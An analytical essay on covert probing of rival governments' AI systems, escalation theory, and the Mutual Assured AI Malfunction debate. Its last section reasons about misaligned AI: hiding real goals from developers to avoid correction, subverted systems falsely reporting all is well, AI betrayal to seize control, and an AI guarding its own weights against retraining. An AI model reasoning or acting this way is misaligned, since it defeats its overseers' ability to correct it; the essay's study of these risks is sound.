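Imagine two rival governments, A and B, that both rely on AI for defence. A worries that B's newest model could disable A's power grid. Querying the model doesn't settle the question, so A hacks into the laboratory that built it. Some months later, B discovers the intrusion. B can't tell whether A was checking the model or looking for a way to sabotage it, and wants to know what A took and what A will do next. A's network is the best place to find out, so B hacks into it.

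The United States responded this way to Moonlight Maze, a series of Russian break-ins in 1998 and 1999. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) reports that the US government hacked back into Russian computers to gather intelligence. The Russians had reached only unclassified networks, but the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told members of Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

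A and B now tighten their security by closing suspicious accounts, publishing less about their models and moving important work to isolated machines. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can then learn less from queries and public documents. If A still wants to know what B's next model can do, it has to start earlier and get further inside, perhaps into the training machines. Hoffman expected similar pressure towards earlier intrusions. The sequence could also stop here if B's new security keeps A out. A would then know even less about B's model and might assume the worst.

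Suppose instead that A gets in again and B doesn't notice. Two years later, the countries' aircraft collide over disputed waters. B expects spying and attacks, so it searches its networks more thoroughly and finds A's intruder in the laboratory that trains its defence model. A may have broken in only to watch for dangerous capabilities, long before anyone foresaw the crisis, but B finds the intruder when war looks possible.

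### Why an old intrusion can look like a coming attack

Buchanan and Cunningham study this last step in a possible crisis between the United States and China. Powerful cyberattacks take so long to prepare that a state that waits for a crisis before starting will almost certainly be too late. The age of A's intrusion therefore shouldn't reassure B, because an intruder who was ready to attack would also have arrived long ago.

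A can't easily reassure B either. If A admits which networks it has entered, B will throw it out. If A promises not to attack, B has little reason to believe the promise, because an intruder can change its plans. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began as spies and only later decided to attack.

Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why B might use force. The most obvious is that B fears its defences will fail once fighting begins, and decides to act while they still work. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes the same pressure on states with nuclear weapons, which might use them early for fear of losing them. B's leaders may also take the crisis itself as proof that A is hostile. Emotions matter too, since anger makes people readier to retaliate, although fear may make them negotiate. Finally, the specialists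 who know that such intrusions are routine may be absent when senior officials decide how to respond.

The 1998 American case known as Solar Sunrise shows how alarming a minor intrusion can be. Hackers got into the US military's logistics and communications networks during a period of tension with Iraq. The general in charge of information operations, John Campbell, worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraq, according to Kello, but an investigation found that the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The officials had time to find this out because, as Buchanan and Cunningham point out, the United States was not in a major crisis. In a crisis, B might not have time to identify an intruder, let alone remove it and clean up the network.

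B might still hold back. Its leaders could decide that a cyberattack would do only limited damage, or that the dispute isn't worth a war. Moderates could also argue for restraint because A's purpose is uncertain. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk of escalation "cannot be dismissed", but they had no military crisis between the two countries in the cyber era to test this on. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether cyber capabilities cause escalation depends on the geopolitical situation. In this sequence, that would mean an intrusion that leads only to a diplomatic protest in a quiet year might lead to war when tensions are already high.

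### The fear of a surprise attack

*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) compares the fear of a surprise attack to meeting an armed burglar at night while holding a gun. Both people might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could build on each other until two rational people fired, even if neither had much reason to at the start.

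He gave each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it carries out a surprise attack, −0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Neither side wants a war, but each might attack anyway, by accident or through irrationality, and both know the probability. If it is 20 percent for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking a side that has chosen to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

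The tipping point with these payoffs is 50 percent. If both sides are below it, each can see that the other has no reason to strike first, so neither has anything further to fear. If either side is above it, both attack. The basic risk alone determines whether war starts in this version. Schelling was surprised that the fears didn't gradually build on each other.

Fears build on each other when the two sides depend on unreliable warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. If B thinks A has become more likely to attack, B will act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to attack A because of a false alarm. A then has more to fear from B, so it makes its own system more sensitive.

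How far the risk of attack rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side starts with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. Both will settle at 4 percent. If they add nine-tenths of a point instead, they will settle at 20 percent, and if they add a full point, the risk will keep rising.

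Software that looks for intruders in an AI laboratory can miss a real intruder or raise a false alarm, just as a system that warns of military attack can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before acting, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other had done so. He suggested that a richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since the rival's false alarms would hurt the richer side too.

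### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how discovering an intrusion could make a first strike seem worthwhile. A host thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is hostile, meaning that the rival will attack if it gets the chance. Hostile rivals break into the host's systems 95 percent of the time. Peaceful ones do so 80 percent of the time, because they also want to know what the host's AI can do. When the host finds that its rival has broken in, the chance that the rival is hostile becomes:

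(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 0.23

This is barely higher than before, because almost everyone breaks in. But the rival can now do more damage, since the host would lose 100 in an attack from inside, up from 40 in an attack from outside. The host can remove the danger completely by striking first, but it loses 15 by doing so.

| | Before the intrusion | After the host discovers it |
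|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival is hostile | 20% | 23% |
| Loss if a hostile rival attacks | 40 | 100 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 8 | 23 |
| Cost of striking first | 15 | 15 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Strike |

Most of the increase in expected loss comes from the greater damage the rival can now do. If the intrusion had changed only the host's opinion of its rival, the expected loss would have risen from 8 to about 9, and the host would have waited. If it had changed only the possible damage, the expected loss would have risen to 20, enough to justify a strike. Before the intrusion, a strike made sense only if the host was at least 37.5 percent sure that its rival was hostile. The intrusion lowers that threshold to 15 percent, which is below the host's original suspicion of 20 percent.

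Kello says this is how states judge threats in general. They look mainly at what others can do, because by the time they are sure of a rival's intentions it may be too late to respond. In the example, the host has a 64 percent chance of mistakenly striking a peaceful rival and a 19 percent chance of striking a hostile one.

### Adding a trusted inspection channel

Suppose that the two sides now set up an inspection channel that they both trust, and that using it doesn't help anyone prepare an attack. Peaceful rivals can get most of their answers with permission, so they break in only 10 percent of the time. Hostile rivals still do so 95 percent of the time. An intrusion is now much stronger evidence:

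(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 0.70

The host still strikes when it finds an intruder, but it finds far fewer peaceful ones, so the chance of striking a peaceful rival falls from 64 to 8 percent. The chance of striking a hostile rival stays at 19 percent. The host therefore has better reason to strike, because an intruder it finds is more likely to be hostile than before.

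The channel has a drawback if striking brings the host a larger loss. If that loss were 30 instead of 15, a host without the channel would tolerate intrusions, because its expected loss from waiting would be only 23. With the channel, the expected loss from waiting after an intrusion would be about 70, so the host would strike. The chance of attacking a peaceful rival would rise from zero to 8 percent. A government that opened such a channel would therefore need to control its own spies, because the other side would be much less likely to tolerate any intrusion it found.

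The benefit also depends on hostile rivals continuing to break in. A careful rival might use the channel to appear cooperative and stay out of the host's networks until it was ready to attack. The host would then learn little from finding no intruder.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Removing the intruder.** If the host can get the rival out, the possible loss falls back to 40 and the expected loss to about 9. Striking is then a mistake as long as the clean-up costs less than about 6. This is one reason why a crisis is dangerous, since it may leave no time for a clean-up.
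- **Retaliation.** A real strike might fail, or the rival might hit back. Either would make waiting more attractive.
- **The rival's own choices.** A rival that expects the host to strike might decide not to break in, or might break in and attack at once.
- **Incomplete information.** The host in the example finds every intrusion and always knows who is responsible. A real host might miss an intruder or blame the wrong country.

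### How much trust does cooperation need?

Two governments that already fear each other may not trust each other enough to open an inspection channel. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how much trust cooperation requires. Trust here means one side's estimate of the chance that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a simple version of his model. A peaceful side gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if the other exploits it. If it has trust *t*, and expects every peaceful rival to cooperate and every hostile one to refuse, its expected payoffs are:

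- cooperate: 2*t* − (1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1
- refuse: *t*

Cooperating is at least as good as refusing only if *t* is 0.5 or more. How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a general formula, in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual conflict 0. Cooperation is possible only if each side thinks the chance that the other is hostile is no more than:

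(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

Here *g* is the payoff from attacking a rival that cooperates, and *l* is the loss from being the one attacked. If both are 0.5, the limit is 50 percent, as in Kydd's version. If subverting an AI system would raise *l* to 4, the limit falls to about 11 percent.

Both sides have to be within the limit. Suppose everyone knows A is peaceful, but A has serious doubts about B. A will refuse to cooperate, and B, expecting this, will refuse too. So a government that proves its own good intentions may achieve nothing unless it can also learn its rival's.

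In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that rivals can build the missing trust by starting small, if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. The first step must be large enough that a hostile state won't cooperate just to set up a bigger betrayal later, but small enough that a peaceful state will risk it. With the payoffs above and trust of only 10 percent, the first step should be worth between 20 and 25 percent as much as the second. Two AI developers might begin by letting each other inspect an older model.

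Yoder and Haynes tested this on people in a laboratory. Cooperative gestures worked best when the first step was of intermediate size, as Kydd's model predicts. But participants cooperated much less often than predicted, and those who began with little trust found it harder to build any. Even after the most convincing gestures, participants remained quite unsure about each other.

Refraining from probing would be a poor first step, because the other side can't see it. Once probing starts, secrecy can also make mistakes harder to recover from. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse two peaceful sides that meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. The two sides eventually recover and cooperate if both know when this has happened. Otherwise, a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict, because a side that encounters hostility can't tell whether its rival is hostile or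 is responding to something it misread.

Covert probing is like the second case. A doesn't know whether B has found its intruder, or what B made of it, so when B later becomes less friendly, A may not realise why. Kydd expected such tragic spirals between peaceful states to be a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this needn't be true when states deal with each other repeatedly, even if mistakes are very rare. On this account, it would help if A and B told each other about the intrusions they discovered, even if neither allowed inspections.

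### What AI might change

Applying this theory to AI is a matter of inference, but some features of AI systems would probably speed up the sequence.

An automated defender could find an intruder and strike back within seconds, before anyone could discover that the culprits were teenagers rather than a rival. Two such defenders could also repeatedly raise each other's sensitivity to threats before a person noticed. Governments could reduce this danger by letting software remove intruders but requiring a person to approve any attack on the other side.

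Retraining can also make an attacker's knowledge of a model out of date, as Hoffman noted. If a flaw has an 80 percent chance of surviving each monthly update, it has only about a 7 percent chance of lasting a year. Axelrod (1979) studied when to use a means of surprise, given that using it reveals it and makes it unavailable for a more important occasion. Regular retraining makes it less attractive to save a flaw for later.

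Discovering an intruder could also set a deadline for both sides. B will want to retrain its model as soon as it learns that A has had access. A may not have planned to attack, but it now has to use what it has learned before B retrains or risk losing the chance, and B knows this. The pressure would be weaker if the flaws A had found were hard to remove, as some were in the Go program KataGo.

Backups would slow the escalation. If B keeps clean copies of its model offline and an attacker ruins the working version, B may lose hours or days instead of the whole system. In the example, if backups limited the loss from an attack to 60 instead of 100, the expected loss after an intrusion would be about 14, and the host would wait. In another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling similarly judges a missile force by how much of it would survive a first strike.

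A backup is useful only if it predates the tampering, and B might not know when that began. The restored model would also have any natural flaws that A had found in the original. Even if B could repair the damage, it might escalate before doing so. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) disputes the common assumption that reversible cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis.

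If AI makes attacks much quicker to prepare, governments will have less need to break in early, as Lohn points out, and there will be fewer old intrusions to find in a crisis. But finding no intruder would no longer reassure them much. In the worked example, if the host could lose more than 75 to an attack by a rival that had not yet broken in, it would have reason to strike on its original 20 percent suspicion, even without finding an intruder.

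## Could mutual probing be stable instead?

Governments have broken into one another's networks for about thirty years, and nobody has shown that an intrusion started a war. This record is the best evidence against the argument's fourth premise, that a host responds to an intruder in ways that leave both sides worse off. Some scholars conclude that states have learned to tolerate being hacked. A newer, more disputed idea is that rival powers would behave better if each could sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

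### Why states put up with intrusions

Joshua Rovner (2019) argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* that most of what people call cyber war is spying with new tools. He described the contest as five activities: collecting information, using it to gain an advantage, undermining the other side's morale and alliances, sabotaging its equipment, and getting into position to collect intelligence if war comes. Spy agencies did all of these before computers, and governments that caught them usually arrested agents or expelled diplomats, then carried on much as before. On this view, a host that can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage need not assume that war is coming, because it expects both from its rivals.

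Intruders also have reasons to hold back. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that cyberattacks usually do only temporary damage, so they achieve little unless the attacker follows up with military force. He and Jon Lindsay added in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that hacking depends on deception. An intruder who does serious damage tends to reveal himself and lose his access, so he often gains more by continuing to listen. Defenders can deceive too, for example by leaving false documents for intruders to find. An AI laboratory might leave a decoy model, and a thief who couldn't tell whether he had the real one would be less confident in any attack he practised on it.

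In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, and Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation* (2019), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett start from the fact that connected networks are always in contact, so no state can withdraw to a safe distance and wait. Beyond spying, each state keeps looking for openings in the others' networks and closing its own. States learn what the others will tolerate by acting and watching the reaction. Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have tacitly agreed not to do anything as harmful as an armed attack. US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement as its approach in 2018.

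An episode from June 2019 fits both accounts. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran at the last minute. According to American press reports, Cyber Command instead attacked computers that Iranian forces had used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The cyberattack let the president respond without killing anyone.

### How victims respond

*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists* (2014), by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, examined publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, drew on an expanded dataset that ran to 2016 and included 272 operations. Few of these aimed at a decisive blow, and attacks generally did not lead to further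 attacks.

Cyberattacks seem to have had little influence even on a war already under way. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 acts of physical violence in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and found no clear effect of the cyberattacks on the violence.

These counts include only operations that became public, and very few of those threatened anything a government would go to war over. Victims may have stayed calm because they had lost little. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) dealt with this problem by holding the damage constant. They asked Americans how the country should respond to attacks made through computers or with conventional or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, even if it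 had done the same harm.

Officers and officials behaved similarly in war games. Schneider reviewed six crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, and in five of them players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes a game in which players managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Players who were given cyber options tended to use them in place of military force, though the Atlantic Council paper mentioned earlier disputes that such operations offer a way out of a crisis.

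*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the game most like probing a rival's AI. It had 580 players, and the researchers varied whether a team had a secret way into the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a weakness. Players who were confident in their access became more willing to attack the other side's forces. They were a greater danger than players who feared for their own system, who did not rush to use nuclear weapons. That fear did lead some players to automate their nuclear forces or let subordinates decide when to use them. If AI rivals behaved like these players, a host that discovered an intruder would be less likely to strike first than the previous section's worked example suggests, and the intruder would be more likely to.

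Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have been calm so far and can even relieve pressure by giving leaders a milder option than force. But they point out that the evidence comes from a time when the major powers had little reason to fight each other. In an acute crisis, they expect the same capabilities to speed up the move to war. The American response to Volt Typhoon is consistent with this argument. The United States removed the intruders where it could, published warnings and complained to China, which is how states respond to spying in peacetime. Nobody knows what it would do if it found the same intruders during a confrontation over Taiwan.

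### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for making mutual access a source of stability. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the other powers to disrupt any project that seems close to succeeding. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

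MAIM depends on espionage, because a state has to know how far its rival has got and what it would have to damage to stop the project. The state could then covertly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the rival a chance to back down. If every government expects such attacks, none should try to build superintelligence alone. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they wouldn't have to rely on spies.

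Buchanan thought the same link between spying and sabotage was dangerous because it would frighten the host into retaliating or intruding back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same fear to make the host stop. They differ partly because Buchanan's host wants to keep its networks safe, which it can't do by making concessions, while a host under MAIM can remove the threat by slowing down one project. But if the host also relies on that project's AI for defense, slowing down may feel like disarming.

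MAIM also reverses the usual advice about security. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says the framework keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says this largely requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. A laboratory that improved its defences for ordinary commercial reasons could upset this balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

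Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the theory is to come true. He takes the case where the United States is ahead and breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60 percent).
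- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show how a theory with three fairly plausible steps can still be more likely wrong than right.

Delaney also mentions a form of sabotage that matters for rival AIs in particular. China might plant a backdoor in an American model during training, or just claim to have done so. American commanders might then not trust the model with sensitive military work. A bluff could be nearly as effective as a real backdoor, since testing can't reliably show that a model has no backdoor.

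### What the critics say

MAIM depends on each side being able to see how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can do this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress. It might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that China was building superintelligence.

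Arnold adds that the spying could itself cause escalation, because an agent sent to monitor a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it. But theft might sometimes reduce tension. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* suggests that stealing models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind, and a state that can copy its rival's AI has less reason to destroy it.

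A threat of sabotage also needs a recognisable trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help, as that trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is too late and too gradual. Developers hand over research to AI a little at a time, so a rival may never see a moment that justifies an attack. Developers also can't easily avoid approaching the threshold, since a model that is better at programming generally is probably also better at AI research.

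Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold needn't be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. This reply is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if a cyberattack blacked out the United States, whereas the automation of research happens inside a company. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could publish little of its best evidence on this, and a foreign government would usually see less.

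Inspections could help, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't aim that threat well until they can see what the rival is doing. They might have to threaten other targets instead, which would look more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can use early, mild sabotage to show what they won't accept, and that governments are unlikely to build an inspection system unless something forces them to.

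It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI notes that developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the crisis exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped. MIRI admits that the sample is small. This mutual sabotage resembles the constant, limited conflict that Fischerkeller and Harknett describe more than it resembles deterrence.

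Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would still be useful if it only made the most dangerous projects slower and more expensive. A rival would have to spend money on defences, and if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions were hostile. But a government might fortify a project only because it feared sabotage, and if its rivals followed Hendrycks and Khoja in treating this as proof of aggression, they would recreate the security dilemma.

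### Pressure to strike early

The most serious objection is that MAIM would encourage states to attack before they were sure. Arnold imagines each side reasoning that the other will strike if it thinks superintelligence is near, so the safe course is to strike first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so each had little to gain from striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would be constantly ready to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

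*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear side of this comparison into a formula. A state will consider a first strike only if what it would gain is worth more than:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, a gain of just over 12 would justify it. If the chance is only 10 percent, the gain would have to be 910. Submarines that can survive an attack therefore protect both sides by lowering π. A race to build the most advanced AI has no equivalent under the paper's assumptions that the winner would dominate the loser completely and that the loser could not retaliate.

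Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why this would make an attack come sooner. A state that expected superintelligence to defeat its nuclear forces would have to attack before the project was finished. It might convince itself that a limited attack, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons, would lead only to a limited war. They use this to argue for agreeing not to race at all, because they think both sides would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify the other's compliance.

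Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM was never meant to work by retaliation. A state disrupts a project because the project threatens it, as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, and the possibility of disruption deters even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They also argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of early or mistaken attacks, and that clearer threats and inspections would reduce it. They are right that the race would be dangerous without MAIM. But under their plan, governments would also prepare sabotage and keep their own projects open to it, which could make an early attack more tempting if the inspections never came.

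Work from 2026 mostly looks for stability elsewhere. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that both disperse their systems, add backups and harden likely targets. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive a conflict. These proposals would restore something like the submarines that survive a nuclear first strike. They also conflict with MAIM, because a country that followed Mazarr's advice to harden its data centres would look hostile to one that followed Hendrycks and Khoja.

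### Would the same restraints work on AI systems?

Everything so far concerns governments that use AI, whose leaders would still have the same aims after losing a model or a data centre. An AI system with its own goals might lose those goals if a rival changed its weights. States stay calm, or might be deterred, because their forces can survive an attack, their losses are usually reversible, they expect to deal with each other again, and they recognise some limits. Each of these reasons is weaker for such an AI system.

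A copy of the AI stored out of the rival's reach would be the closest equivalent to a missile submarine that survives a first strike. But identical copies of a model share the same flaws, so an input that subverts one would probably subvert them all, whereas an enemy has to find submarines one at a time. A stored copy also can't retaliate unless somebody notices the attack and starts the copy running. A subverted system might report that all was well, or help the attacker find the copy.

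Failed attempts could go unnoticed too, which would lower the gain needed to justify a strike. With a 10 percent chance of success, the formula above put that gain at 910. If the host noticed only one failed attempt in ten, the expected damage from retaliation would fall from 100 to 10, and a gain of 100 would be enough. An AI system could raise the required gain again by watching for intruders more carefully or by relying on several differently built models, which would be less likely to share a flaw.

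A government that loses files to a hacker wants to restore them and can. An AI whose goals were changed in an attack would have no reason to change them back, since its new goals would make the change seem like an improvement. Someone else would have to notice the change and restore an earlier version. A developer could do this for a system it trusted, but a misaligned AI that had been hiding its real goals could not safely ask for this help, because an investigation might reveal those goals and lead the developer to remove them. The AI would then lose its original goals whether or not the developer repaired the damage.

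Repeated dealings restrain states because a state that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how this restraint could fail. Suppose that two AI systems play it indefinitely and value each round at 90 percent of the one before. Constant cooperation is worth 30 to each. A system that betrays its partner gets 5 once and then, because trust has collapsed, 1 in every later round. This is worth only 14 in total, so cooperating is better. But if the betrayal gave the system permanent control of its partner, it could get 5 in every round, worth 50 in total. Betrayal is therefore the better choice if the chance of gaining control is above about 44 percent. Other AI systems might punish the betrayer, if they found out and were strong enough.

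*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same weakness in promises between states. A country's reputation protects its rivals only while it needs their cooperation, and a country with overwhelming power might stop needing it. The paper also notes that a state's intentions can change with its leaders. This could happen faster with AI, because a developer may retrain or replace a system within weeks. A rival that had learned to trust one version would have to start again with the next. An AI that controlled its own training could avoid this by keeping its weights unchanged, if it could prove that it had done so.

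Tacit limits depend on lines that both sides can see. Schelling thought that enemies who can't bargain openly tend to settle on conspicuous lines, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. For AI systems, the clearest line would be between reading a rival's weights and changing them, because a host can often detect a change. But that line would still permit prompt injections and attacks rehearsed on a stolen copy.

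AI systems may also lack the reluctance to escalate that Kreps and Schneider found in people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and they were playing roles rather than protecting anything of their own. Newer models might be more careful, but the surveys and war games with human players are no reason to assume so.

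Deterrence by sabotage might carry over better if the systems could threaten to disable each other but could not change each other's goals. A system whose power was cut would stop acting but could later resume with its goals intact, so the possible loss would be closer to what states already tolerate. Each system would still have to believe that its rival had only enough access to shut it down, and a system could not monitor its weights while it was off.
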